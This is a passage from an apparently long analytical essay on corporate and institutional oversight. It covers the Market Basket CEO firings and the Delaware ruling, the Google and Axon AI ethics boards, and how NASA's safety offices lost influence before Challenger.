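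Market Basket has ninety stores, more than 30,000 employees and almost $8 billion in annual sales. The fullest account of both firings comes from the lawsuit over the second. After a three-day trial in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, the judge ruled for the directors in a 125-page opinion, *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026).

### The walkout of 2014

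The founders' descendants had split into two branches, which fought in court from 1990. Each branch chose two of the company's seven directors, and they picked the other three together. Demoulas had worked at the company full time since the 1970s and became chief executive in 2008. He ran the stores very well and saw little need for a board. In 2012 he told the directors, "There's only one boss in the company."

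By June 2014 a relative who usually voted with the chief executive had changed sides, so the rival branch of the family, led by his cousin Arthur S. Demoulas, controlled most of the shares. That branch had replaced two directors, and the new board majority fired the chief executive. The directors complained that he had not given them information or met with them when they asked. He later admitted under oath that he had not provided the information.

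Most employees stopped work, whereas OpenAI's staff in 2023 only threatened to leave. Many suppliers refused to fill orders, customers joined a boycott, and eventually all the stores closed. According to Market Basket's *Verified Complaint Pursuant to 8 Del. C. § 225(a)* (2025), the chain lost about $750 million in sales in a few weeks. Laster found that the losses nearly bankrupted it. In July Demoulas proposed that he and his three sisters, Frances, Glorianne and Caren, buy out their cousins. In August the two sides agreed on a price of $1.6 billion, which the siblings financed with debt, and he returned to his old job.

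The board had the legal power to dismiss him and the support of a majority of the owners, and no court had found the firing unlawful. The board lost because staff, suppliers and customers withheld their cooperation, and the owners chose to sell rather than wait for them to give in.

Demoulas maintains that he had nothing to do with the walkout or the boycott. Laster didn't believe him, and compared his role to that of Henry II, who never actually ordered his knights to kill Thomas Becket. Demoulas's top lieutenant testified that Demoulas had asked more than once whether they could get store managers to lock the doors if the other branch fired him. But Demoulas could not order customers to boycott the stores, and low prices and a profit-sharing plan had made customers and employees very loyal to the chain. The 2014 revolt probably had both organisers and willing followers.

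### Three directors he did not choose

After the buyout, each sister owned 20.4% of the company, Demoulas owned 28.4%, and a trust for the siblings' fourteen children held the rest. No family member sat on the new five-person board, but four of its members had served on the old one. Demoulas testified that he could not think of anything he wanted that the directors had voted against. The board made his personal lawyer, Andrea Batchelder, its secretary, and she testified that she generally wrote the minutes to protect management.

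In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, a successful chief executive uses each vacancy to make the board friendlier. Demoulas was successful but lacked the votes to do this, because the shareholders elected the directors and his sisters together held 61%. The sisters felt he had shut them out of the company. In 2019 one of them, Glorianne, wrote to him that she was proud of his work but that support "doesn't mean Blind Compliance". He did not answer her letters.

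The sisters elected three outside directors: Steve Collins, an investor, in 2019; Jay Hachigian, a corporate lawyer, in 2021; and Michael Keyes, a property executive, in October 2023. All three were independent in the usual sense, with no job at the company and no tie to its management. But they owed their seats to his sisters, and he later based his legal case on that.

Even with a majority on the board, the new directors received little information. Demoulas came to meetings alone and told directors that he did not use email. He also did not want them at headquarters, so they met in hotels. From 2019 to 2021 the board received annual budgets because the company's lenders required them. The budgets stopped after the company repaid the loan, and the board apparently could not get them from Demoulas on its own.

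The question of his successor made the conflict more urgent. He told the board that either his daughter or his son, both in their early thirties, would take over, and then refused to bring them to meetings. The sisters would accept neither. Collins and Hachigian feared another fight like the one in 2014, this time between the siblings.

In April 2024 the board unanimously gave Demoulas a bonus and a raise. Soon afterwards Collins drew up a report card that gave him an A for running the business, a B for payouts to shareholders, and a D for succession, communication and his treatment of the family. Hachigian listed the board's options, from doing nothing to replacing Demoulas at once. He thought replacing Demoulas might disrupt the stores, but that waiting would increase the risk. Demoulas later argued that directors with real complaints would have raised them when they set his pay. Laster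 accepted that withholding the raise would have been highly provocative. Even so, the directors had by then told Demoulas little about their concerns in writing.

### The Issues List

On 22 August 2024 the three outsiders outvoted the other two directors and handed Demoulas a written list of five items:

- He would give the board annual and quarterly budgets.
- He would ask for its approval before committing to any capital project above $10 million.
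- The heads of the main departments would present at board meetings.
- The company would not celebrate the 2014 walkout and boycott, whose tenth anniversary was that summer.
- He would help find a qualified successor, and the leadership would not pass to his children.

Hachigian had first tried to win over Bill Shea, the chairman and Demoulas's closest friend on the board. Shea promised at least three times to support the plan, but Laster inferred that he then warned Demoulas about it. At the meeting, Shea voted against handing over the list.

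The directors later claimed in their lawsuit that they had adopted a formal resolution directing Demoulas to comply. Laster found that they had presented the items as proposals, but that the proposals were serious and Demoulas should have tried to meet them. Demoulas did very little. Within a week a large media campaign was celebrating the walkout. In November, minutes before the public announcement, one of his lieutenants emailed the directors that the company had bought a site in Scarborough, Maine.

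The directors complained about when they learned of the Scarborough purchase. Demoulas had notified them without giving them any chance to stop it, a clear example of bypassing an overseer. Hachigian testified that he had never worried about the company wasting money on such projects, and the managers who took over continued with the store. WCYY's *Market Basket Sets Grand Opening Date For Scarborough, Maine, Store* (2026) gave the opening date as 6 November 2026.

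In January 2025 the sisters removed Terry Carleton, the other director who sided with Demoulas. At the board meeting six days later, Demoulas asked each director whether they would fire him despite the company's results. Hachigian and Collins said they would, depending on the circumstances. Keyes did not know. In March the three replaced Shea with Hachigian as chairman, and Demoulas called them "incompetent" and "classless" and walked out.

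### Suspension before dismissal

The directors now prepared for a fight. In January Hachigian had asked Stephen Bebis, a friend of Caren's, if he would serve as interim chief executive. Hachigian and Collins had also asked a recently retired company executive, who doubted it, whether staff would walk out if anything happened to Demoulas.

In April they heard a more worrying report from Frances's son Michael, who ran the deli and seafood departments. He said Demoulas's lieutenants were pressing store managers to be ready to choose sides, and the retired executive had heard the same. The directors then learned that Demoulas had paid employees $15 million in bonuses to thank them for 2014, without asking the board.

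They hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and three public relations firms, and on 16 May they formed an executive committee of themselves with all the board's powers. They left out Shea because they expected him to tell Demoulas everything. On 27 May the committee suspended Demoulas on full pay. It also suspended his lieutenants Joseph Schmidt and Tom Gordon, his two children and his brother-in-law. Hachigian and Collins delivered the letters by hand the next day, and the directors told the press about "credible allegations" that the group was organising a walkout. Employees therefore heard a reason for the decision the day they learned of it, but they could not see the evidence.

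Demoulas's spokeswoman set up a website that published the directors' and sisters' contact details, and some of the directors and sisters received death threats. The board fired Schmidt and Gordon in July. Over six days in August, the two men visited 26 stores and talked to the staff. A Massachusetts judge then barred them from company property. The sisters removed Shea from the board on 7 August.

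Quinn Emanuel's lawyers interviewed the directors and 24 current and former employees. On 2 September they reported that Demoulas had "condoned, and more likely orchestrated" a plan for a walkout and boycott if the board dismissed him. Several employees confirmed that his lieutenants had encouraged a walkout. Two former federal prosecutors led the inquiry, but their firm was hardly neutral, since it had advised the directors before the suspension and represented them at the trial. Demoulas denied at trial knowing of any such plan. Laster found his denial not credible, and accepted the three directors' testimony that the lieutenants would not have acted without his knowledge and approval. Laster also disbelieved Demoulas's explanation for not disclosing the temporary phones he and his lieutenants had used to talk during the suspension.

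Mediation failed in early September. On 9 September the three remaining directors voted to fire Demoulas without cause. The bylaws let the board remove an officer at any time, but gave an officer facing removal for cause the right to hear and answer the allegations first. That night the company and its directors sued him under a Delaware law that lets a director ask the Court of Chancery to decide who rightfully holds a corporate office. The suit could bring a quick and binding ruling, so managers and suppliers would not have to decide for themselves whose instructions to follow.

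### What staff, shoppers and sales did in 2025

Laster's chronology of 2025 contains no walkout, store closures or suppliers refusing orders. A group of senior managers, including Michael, ran the business during the suspension. After the firing, the board made the chief financial officer interim chief executive. Laster wrote that the company had performed well since Demoulas left, but gave no figures.

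In the September complaint, Market Basket claimed that sales at existing stores had risen since the suspension. The company is family-owned and does not have to publish its accounts, so the only source for this claim is the directors who had removed Demoulas. If sales did rise in the first three months, customers probably did not boycott the chain on anything like the scale of 2014, even though the *Boston Globe* ran an opinion piece on 1 August urging a boycott and Demoulas's campaign promoted it.

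Opinion among the staff is harder to gauge, because nobody seems to have published a poll of store employees. On 11 August employees at headquarters published an open letter rejecting what Demoulas's allies were telling the press. "These people do not speak for us," they wrote, and dozens of others later signed it. But the company had more than 30,000 employees, and the signers worked for the managers whom the letter praised. As with the OpenAI letter, people may have signed for reasons other than conviction. Another employee complained to the board and asked for Demoulas's return, and the directors' lawyers suspected that his publicists had written her complaint.

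### Demoulas's case

In *Defendant's Answer to Verified Complaint Pursuant to 8 Del. C. § 225(a)* (2025), Demoulas asked the court to reinstate him. He accused his sisters of conspiring to remove him to increase payouts from the company (WBUR, 2025). At the end of the trial, his lawyers argued that a family quarrel, rather than legitimate concerns about his management, had driven the firing (Bloomberg Law, *Beloved New England Grocery Chain's Family Feud Trial Winds Down*, 2026).

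Demoulas's lawyers pointed to his sixteen years of excellent performance. The directors largely agreed, since they had awarded him bonuses and one had given him an A. Laster accepted that Demoulas was a good operator and that the directors had not removed him over problems with the business.

Demoulas also had some evidence that the directors served his sisters. When Keyes joined the board, Frances and Caren discussed a strategy for moving against their brother, and Caren later texted, "At least we're no longer playing defense." Hachigian told the sisters' children that it was their decision who would manage the company. He also tried to relabel certain payouts in a way that would have weakened Demoulas's position in a separate lawsuit over the family trust. After the January 2025 meeting, Hachigian deleted Demoulas's statement that he was open to other successors from the draft minutes and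 replaced it with one that he was unwilling to change his position. Afterward, Frances thanked Hachigian "for going the distance with us."

Laster answered each point. The sisters held most of the votes, so they and their heirs really would decide who ran the company. Hachigian wanted a neutral label for the payouts. The edit to the minutes was "questionable" but did not prove bad faith. Directors may listen to the owners who elected them, and in this company a family quarrel was a shareholder dispute that could wreck the business. He also noted that the three men had joined at different times, had repeatedly held Frances back, and had held a majority for more than a year and a half before using it against Demoulas.

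These answers are persuasive on whether the directors acted honestly, but less so on whether they were independent, because the sisters had removed two directors who sided with their brother, and the remaining three must have known they could be removed too. The most direct test of his claim about money would be the company's payouts since the firing, but the opinion contains no figures for them.

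### How closely a court looks at a firing

Delaware judges ask whether a board's directors had the legal power to make a decision, and then whether they used that power fairly. By the time of the trial, nobody disputed that the firing was legally valid, so the only question left was whether it was fair.

Judges normally assess fairness under the business judgment rule. They presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision was in the company's best interests. Unless a challenger disproves one of these, the judge asks only whether the decision was rational, meaning a logical way to pursue the company's goals. An earlier Delaware judge called this "something as close to non-review as our law contemplates."

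To escape the rule, Demoulas had to prove that at least two of the three directors had a conflict of interest, had been careless or had acted in bad faith. Bad faith means intentionally pursuing a purpose other than the good of the company, such as helping one group of shareholders at the expense of the rest. If he had succeeded, the directors would have had to show that their decision was entirely fair, in both process and result. They had not tried to, so he would have won.

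Demoulas challenged the suspension rather than the firing, because his campaign after the suspension had given the directors ample grounds to fire him. Laster assumed for the sake of argument that the suspension was the decision that mattered, but still ruled for the directors. Demoulas complained that they had acted on hearsay and should have investigated first. Laster replied that a boardroom does not follow the rules of evidence, and that how much to find out before acting is itself a business judgment.

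The ruling is therefore weak evidence that the firing was wise, since a board that had misjudged Demoulas in good faith would probably have won too. Laster wrote that only time would tell how the directors' decisions would turn out. *There's Only One Boss* (2026), a commentary on the case by the law firm Goodwin, advises that strong financial results matter but will not protect a chief executive, and that good process often decides such disputes.

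### Whether a board must give warning

Demoulas also argued that the three directors had tricked or excluded their two colleagues. They had kept the Issues List from Carleton until the meeting at which they presented it, and had replaced Shea as chairman. Demoulas's lawyers relied on several Delaware cases in which judges had undone a board's action because some directors had hidden their plans from another.

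In *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002), a founder with more than 70% of the votes was running a company that could not pay its staff. The two other directors secretly arranged a rescue by an outside investor, whose purchase would end the founder's control. They presented it at a board meeting, approved it over his objection and fired him. The judge held that they should have told him beforehand, because he could have used his votes to remove them first. The judge accepted that neither a director nor a controlling shareholder normally has a right to such a warning, and Laster could not see why someone who was both should have one. The right would let a chief executive with enough power over who sits on the board block any attempt at removal.

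The Delaware Supreme Court ruled on a clearer case of deceit in *Bäcker v. Palisades* (2021). A company's ousted founder asked that draft resolutions strengthening his successor's position be circulated before a board meeting, "so that we may all do our homework", while secretly planning to use the meeting to take the job back. The deception led another director to attend, giving the meeting a quorum, and the court held that the founder's actions there were invalid.

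Laster drew a rule against deception from these cases. Directors may keep quiet about what they plan to raise at a regular meeting, but they may not lie about it or tell misleading half-truths. If a special meeting requires notice of its business, leaving a planned item out of the notice can be enough to undo the result. The law firm Akin Gump reads the opinion the same way. Both meetings Demoulas complained about were regular, and nobody had lied about them.

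Laster also allowed the executive committee to exclude Shea, since the directors rationally expected him to pass on what he heard. He warned that an excluded director could have a strong case if a committee took over the board's work for a long time.

Demoulas was not a director, so the case did not directly test what a board owes a chief executive who sits on it. Laster thinks the older cases no longer bind anyone, but he is a trial judge, and the Supreme Court in *Bäcker* treated them as sound decisions about deception. A board planning to dismiss a founder who can replace its members should therefore not assume it may keep the plan secret.

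The two sides could not agree on the wording of the final order and sent Laster competing versions on 27 April 2026, according to *Attorneys reflect on Delaware court's backing of Market Basket CEO firing* (2026). Slutsky, a litigator quoted by Goodwin (2026), expected any appeal to be "a major uphill battle". Demoulas decided not to appeal. His spokeswoman told Boston 25 News that he still disagreed vehemently with the ruling, but that Delaware's courts overwhelmingly favour boards. InsideLowell's *Demoulas Will Not Appeal Court Ruling* reported that he was not giving up but had not announced his next step.

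### Why 2025 did not repeat 2014

In both 2014 and 2025, the board had the legal power to dismiss Demoulas and the support of owners who held a majority of the votes. Both times it accused him of much the same conduct, and his business results were excellent. None of these factors can explain why the outcomes differed, but several other things changed between the two firings.

| | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
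| First step | Dismissal | Paid suspension of Demoulas and five allies |
| Managers loyal to him | Mostly still at work when the protests began | Top lieutenants suspended, then barred from the stores |
| Who ran the company | Two executives from outside, Felicia Thornton and James Gooch | Long-serving managers, then the chief financial officer |
| His sisters | On his side | Behind the directors |
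| Cost of buying out the majority | $1.6 billion, shared with his sisters | Roughly $2.9 billion, without them |
| Result | All the stores closed, and he returned | The stores stayed open, and he did not return |

The suspensions may have prevented a revolt. In the earlier example, ten managers have thresholds from 0 to 9, and all of them end up joining. If the board suspends the two with thresholds of 0 and 1, the other eight each wait for at least two people to act first, so nobody does, even though they like the chief executive as much as before. But if they hear that the two suspended managers are protesting outside and count them, the manager with a threshold of 2 joins, then the next, until all eight have joined. On this view, keeping Schmidt and Gordon out of the stores mattered as much as removing them from their jobs.

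However, Schmidt and Gordon did get into 26 stores in August, while the call for a boycott was fresh, and no strike followed. By then at least, the staff do not seem to have been close to walking out. The suspension may have helped by giving employees two months to see that their stores could run without Demoulas. Or they may never have been willing to strike again, as the retired executive had suspected in January. In 2014 staff walked out to back a man of 59 against a rival branch of the family. In 2025 he was 70, he wanted to hand over to his inexperienced children, and his opponents were the sisters who had helped buy the company back.

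Ownership may have mattered more than any of this. In 2014 the walkout could end with a sale, because the cousins were willing to sell and the siblings could raise the money. In 2024 Collins valued the company at $4.8 billion or more, which would make the sisters' 61.3% worth about $2.9 billion if the company had little debt. Demoulas would have had to raise that alone, and the sisters had shown no wish to sell. A strike could still have pressured them to reinstate him, but employees had less reason to expect it to succeed.

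These changes all came together, so two firings cannot show which change was decisive. There may also have been no revolt to prevent. The evidence of a planned walkout comes from rumours, one passed on by a nephew whose mother was in conflict with Demoulas, and from interviews by the board's own lawyers. If the lieutenants were only talking, the suspensions prevented nothing, and the directors' careful preparation may have had little to do with the outcome. Store managers could help settle the question by describing what they had heard in spring 2025 and what they would have done if Demoulas had called on them.

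## The ethics boards of Google and Axon

The boards of OpenAI and Market Basket could dismiss a chief executive, but an advisory ethics board has no comparable power. A company invites outsiders to join, shows them plans the public has not seen, asks for their advice and then makes its own decision. The members usually have no veto, so if they dislike a decision they can only argue, go public or leave.

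Google announced an ethics board in 2019 and cancelled it nine days later. Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun and is the largest American producer of police body cameras, ran one for four years and changed several products on its advice. In June 2022 nine of its twelve members resigned over a plan to put Tasers on drones.

### Google's nine-day council

In June 2018 Google published principles for its work on AI. On 26 March 2019 its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider hard questions that arose under these principles, such as face recognition. Walker (2019) wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the eight members would meet four times that year, starting in April, and that Google would publish a summary of their discussions. The members included the philosopher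 Luciano Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

On 1 April a group of employees published an open letter asking Google to remove James for views they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", as Kowitt (2019) reported in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council*. Within days nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outside experts and advocates had signed it, according to Common Dreams (2019). MIT Technology Review noted that the appointment of Dyan Gibbens was also contentious. Her company developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, and thousands of Google employees had already protested against Google's work on drone imagery for the US Air Force. A third member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew.

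On 4 April Google added a note to Walker's announcement, writing that the council "can't function as we wanted" and that the company was "going back to the drawing board".

The petitioners had asked Google to drop only James, but it dropped the whole council. If Google had kept her, the council would have started work while thousands of the people whose projects it was to discuss were protesting against it. If Google had removed her, it would have let employees decide who could sit on the council, and conservatives could have complained that the council heard only one side. Walker had promised "diverse perspectives", and a company with users of every political persuasion has some reason to consult a prominent conservative. The employees argued that someone with James's views should not be advising on fairness.

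In Suchman's terms, the council lacked moral legitimacy with a large part of its audience. It was also too new to have any other kind, because it had not yet given any advice that might have won people over.

### How Axon's board gained influence

Axon's board also met opposition at the start. Axon set it up in 2018, and that April a coalition of civil rights groups wrote to the new members with "serious concerns" about the company's products, in a letter hosted by the digital rights group EFF (2018). According to the board's *First Report* (Axon AI Ethics Board, 2019), Axon had invited people from civil liberties and racial justice organisations to join, but most declined. Some were reluctant because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements.

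These critics worked outside Axon, so the company could carry on without them, and the board had time to show what it could do. At their first meeting the members drew up operating principles, written as promises by Axon to the board, including one to consult it at the earliest stages of a new product. Members sent engineers detailed questions and got detailed answers, and Rick Smith, the founder and chief executive, regularly came to meetings. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of the two full meetings. Some members turned the money down or gave it to charity. The non-disclosure agreements covered products in development, but members could talk freely about a product once Axon had made it public.

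Axon's ethics board did not approve or reject products. Even so, in 2019 it concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to use on body cameras, and Axon announced that it would leave the technology out. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media after the board objected. The board also influenced how Axon saw its own job. At early meetings, Axon's managers had said that they could not tell police forces how to use the products. The members kept disputing this, and found that Axon's leaders began to take the point seriously.

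### The Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told its ethics board that it planned to develop ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or a robot. The fullest account of what followed is *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), which the nine board members who later resigned wrote with the Policing Project at New York University. It gives only their side, though Axon confirmed the result of the board's vote.

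The members considered only the use they found most persuasive. A Taser has a range of 25 feet at most, so officers facing an armed person from further away often use a gun. A flying Taser might save that person's life. The members designed a small trial with all the safeguards they wanted, then voted on whether Axon should run it, rather than debating armed drones in general. A human would make every decision to fire, and only after a supervisor had unlocked the weapon. Police forces would need permission from elected lawmakers, and would have to investigate each use and publish a report on it. Axon could disable the drones of a force that misused them.

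In May 2022 the members voted eight to four against the trial, even though they assumed that Axon would adopt every safeguard. The four in favour stressed that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and thought the drone was worth trying in a few cities. The eight doubted that written rules would restrain the police. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality, and the law often shields officers who break the rules from liability. One study found that in any given year, Florida's police forces employed nearly 1,100 officers whom an agency had previously fired. Research on ordinary Tasers was mixed. In Chicago, officers used force 10% more often after they got Tasers and fired their guns no less often, though the use of force fell after Axon changed its training materials.

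Within two weeks of the vote, a gunman murdered 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it had begun developing a Taser drone to stop mass shootings. The drones would be stationed in schools and other public places, and a remote operator would use live camera feeds to fly one at the attacker. Fortune (2022) reported that the operator could ram the attacker with the drone if the Taser failed. Axon expected a working prototype in 2023 and a finished system in 2024.

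The board had talked briefly about school shootings but had never evaluated drones for them, and Axon told it of the plan only shortly before announcing it. "I begged Rick not to go public with the weaponized drone plan," said Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the board, in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). In its press release, which UAS Vision reproduced, Axon disclosed that most of the board's members had voted against a drone project, and it asked them for more advice. The board answered that the decision to announce the plan was "deeply regrettable".

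On Sunday 5 June one member told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning. Later that day Smith said Axon was pausing the project. The nine published their reasons on Monday in a statement on the Policing Project's website. They accused Axon of ignoring its promise to consult them. They had warned for years against constant live surveillance, and now Axon was proposing it for schools. They thought the drones had no realistic chance of solving the problem of mass shootings, and many felt Axon was exploiting the recent murders.

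Nine board members resigned but only eight had voted against the trial, so at least one who had wanted Axon to test the drone also left. The resignations were therefore at least partly about how Axon had treated the board. The members wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only", and that Axon had rejected their advice before. This time Axon had acted before they could give any.

Smith argued that people needed to discuss new ideas while they still cared about the problem. He told the press that the announcement was meant to "initiate a conversation" (Balsamo, Associated Press), and he regretted that some members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. He conceded that Axon had moved quickly, but called the school drone "an idea, not a product" in a statement printed by Police Magazine. Friedman asked what the emergency was, since the drones were two years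 away on Axon's own timetable. Friedman's argument is strong, because a crisis can justify acting without consulting anyone only if acting sooner helps, and a few more weeks of review would not have delayed any rescue.

### What Axon has done since

Axon remained interested in armed drones after the pause. By January 2023 Smith was talking to teachers and policymakers to win support for them, and in July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. The Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder that promotes nonviolence, proposed that Axon stop developing Taser drones. Axon replied that officers could probably have used a drone instead of a gun in 57% of fatal police shootings, but did not share its analysis when The Markup asked. That September a spokesman said that the company was still in the early stages and had nothing to sell. The resignations may not be the only cause of the delay, since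 the prototype planned for 2023 may have been harder to build than Smith had hoped.

Axon's drone business has since grown in another direction. In June 2024 it launched a system with Skydio, an American drone maker, that sends a drone to emergencies ahead of officers. DroneXL (2024) listed docking stations, flight software and evidence storage in the package, but no Taser. In November 2026 Axon announced that it would invest $1.2 billion in Skydio and become the only distributor of Skydio's drones to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to SecurityInfoWatch (2026).

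In September 2022 Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of community leaders and academics. Axon calls the council independent, but one of the company's executive vice presidents led it in 2023. The Markup found no public reports by the council, and the old board's reports were no longer on Axon's website. Axon has since published a report on the council's 2023 work. Axon says in *Our commitment to responsible innovation* that the council reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year.

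The old board's best-known achievement lasted about six years. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that looked for the faces of about 7,000 people on watch lists, according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become much more accurate. The board had advised waiting until face recognition worked far better, and equally well for people of every race and gender, so the trial did not plainly contradict its advice. Friedman wanted Axon to publish evidence that the technology now meets that standard. Axon acknowledged that distance, light and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. The board had also insisted that no government should adopt the technology without open public debate, and the trial fell well short of that. Alberta's privacy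 commissioner received the police force's risk assessment on the day the police and Axon announced the trial.

### Resignation as a tool

When the nine members resigned, Axon lost their expertise and could no longer tell customers that respected outsiders were checking its work. The resignations also put the dispute in the national news and turned nine well-informed advisers into public critics. They had more effect on the drone project than the vote did, since Axon went ahead after the vote and paused the project only when the members resigned.

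But a mass resignation, like that of NASA's outside safety advisers in 2003, can happen only once. Suppose a company would earn $2 million by ignoring its ethics board on each of four products, and a mass resignation would cost it $5 million. If only one product were at stake, ignoring the board would lose the company $3 million. But the members can't resign again over the other three, so ignoring the board on all four would earn $8 million at a one-time cost of $5 million, a net gain of $3 million. The threat of resignation therefore protects a board only if losing it would cost the company more than following all its future advice, or if customers would insist on an equally independent replacement.

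Nothing suggests that Smith reasoned this way, and he had asked the board to keep advising. But the effect was similar, because Axon chose the replacements and gave them a narrower job.

The members might have done better to warn Smith that they would leave. Their statement mentions pleading with the company, but not threatening to resign. They had stayed after earlier rejections, so he may have expected them to stay again. If he had believed such a warning, he might have delayed the announcement, and Axon would still have had its board.

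The members still left a public report, which Axon had agreed to before the dispute. Axon's announcement of the drone left them free to discuss it. The report contains the full list of safeguards and the arguments on both sides of the vote, so a city council that is offered armed drones can use it whatever Axon does. The members gave up the chance to influence the school drone from inside, but that was probably a small loss because Axon had already committed itself in public.

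### Whether such boards are decoration

Critics call it ethics-washing when a company talks about ethics to fend off criticism and regulation without changing what it does. Green (2021) calls the technology industry's ethics efforts "vague and toothless" in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, and argues that they let companies call themselves ethical while carrying on much as before. The AI researcher Meredith Whittaker applied the term ethics-washing to Google's council. Axon's old board is a better test of this criticism because it had time to do some work.

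Defenders of Axon's board can point to the products that changed. Axon gave up face recognition in June 2019, a year before Amazon suspended police use of its own system, so it was not simply following the industry. The board also pressed for laws on licence plate readers, the cameras that record passing cars, which a board that existed to fend off regulation would be unlikely to do. Nor was the board decoupled from the company's decisions, at least until 2022, since Axon had shown it the drone more than a year before the vote.

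However, Axon probably lost little by giving up an unreliable technology. The drone mattered much more to Smith, who had described a Taser drone stopping an attack on a daycare centre in his 2019 book *The End of Killing*. The board's advice changed what Axon did when its leader had no strong wish to do otherwise. This influence is useful, because companies do many harmful things inadvertently, but it is much weaker than the power to stop a determined chief executive.

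Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from the board, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop". Axon now faces some pressure from Congress. Hawley (2026), who chairs a US Senate subcommittee on crime, wrote to Smith in September that he was investigating how Axon collects, keeps and shares data from its AI surveillance cameras.

### A proposal for stronger boards

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) cited the failures at Google and Axon as evidence that such boards are hard to design. They wrote for companies that build the most advanced AI, and set out five choices with several options under each. Google and Axon chose as follows:

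| Choice | Google's council | Axon's board |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Discuss questions under Google's AI principles | Advise on AI products, including those in development |
| Legal structure | Panel set up by the company | Panel set up by the company, with written promises from it |
| Members | Eight, named by Google | First named by Axon, later proposed and approved by the board |
| Decisions | Advice only | Advice only, by majority vote if necessary |
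| Resources | Four meetings planned | Two full meetings a year, pay, and answers from engineers |

Axon's board was the stronger of the two on almost every row, but its decisions were not binding. Schuett and colleagues note that a board's decisions can be binding, as those of Meta's Oversight Board are for posts on Facebook and Instagram. They also suggest that an ethics board could be a separate organisation, such as a nonprofit, with a contract that governs its relationship with the company. A contract could have turned Axon's promise to consult its board into a duty that a court might enforce. But a company has to agree to such a contract, and it can decline to renew it.

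Another of their options is for the ethics board to advise the company's directors, who can replace the chief executive. Axon's ethics board dealt mainly with Smith and his staff. If it had advised the directors, it could have appealed to them when it disagreed with Smith, though this would have helped only if they were willing to overrule a successful founder. Schuett and colleagues also warn that if other teams rely on the ethics board to catch risks, they may check their own work less carefully.

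## NASA's safety offices from Challenger to Starliner

The safety offices at NASA, the US space agency, lost their influence over years, not in one public dispute as Axon's advisers did. They stayed on the organisation chart, but engineers and managers came to make the important decisions without them. NASA lost two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and seven astronauts died in each. Both times, investigators told the agency to make its safety offices independent. In 2024 NASA had to decide whether two astronauts should return to Earth in Boeing's faulty Starliner capsule, and that decision gives some evidence of how much had changed.

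### The safety staff nobody mentioned

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, because hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate. The commission was surprised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff in many hours of testimony, and it titled its report's chapter on them "The Silent Safety Program" (Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, 1986).

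Many of the safety staff worked for the people whose work they checked. At the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, the head of quality assurance reported to the director in charge of developing the hardware. At the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, most safety groups reported to the supervisors who prepared shuttles for launch. NASA's chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety and a staff of 20, one of whom spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another a tenth.

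NASA had also cut back its safety work after declaring the shuttle "operational" in 1982, because managers expected routine flights to need less checking. In 1983 the safety director at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, which ran the shuttle programme, proposed a change to the reporting rules. After the change, Marshall no longer had to tell the programme's managers about safety problems or trends in them. The director later said he had wanted to streamline the system. The safety office had given up the information it needed without any leader forcing it to.

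Engineers found damage to the type of booster joint that failed on Challenger only once in the first nine shuttle flights, but on more than half of the next sixteen. Nobody plotted the trend, though Marshall's quality director told the commission that, when properly assembled, the data "just jumps off the page at you". In 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a formal bar on launching because of O-ring damage, then waived it six times in a row. His superiors in the launch chain did not know about the bar or the waivers.

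### Proving that a launch is unsafe

On 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous flight the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and more gas had leaked past the first ring than on any flight before it. Rubber O-rings seal slowly when they are cold, which Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared to pushing a brick instead of a sponge into a crack.

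The evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers and managers held a telephone conference with NASA managers at Marshall and Kennedy. Nobody thought to invite the safety staff. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

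Testimony to the Rogers Commission shows that Mulloy had serious arguments. Gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C), so cold was not clearly the cause. An O-ring had sealed in two laboratory tests at 30°F (−1°C). Thiokol was in effect proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights, and the rule might have grounded the shuttle until April. When NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could not.

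The 24 successful shuttle flights before Challenger were weaker evidence of safety than they sound. If each launch had a 4% chance of disaster, 24 in a row would still succeed about 38% of the time (0.96^24).

Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that no one was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation not to launch. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke.

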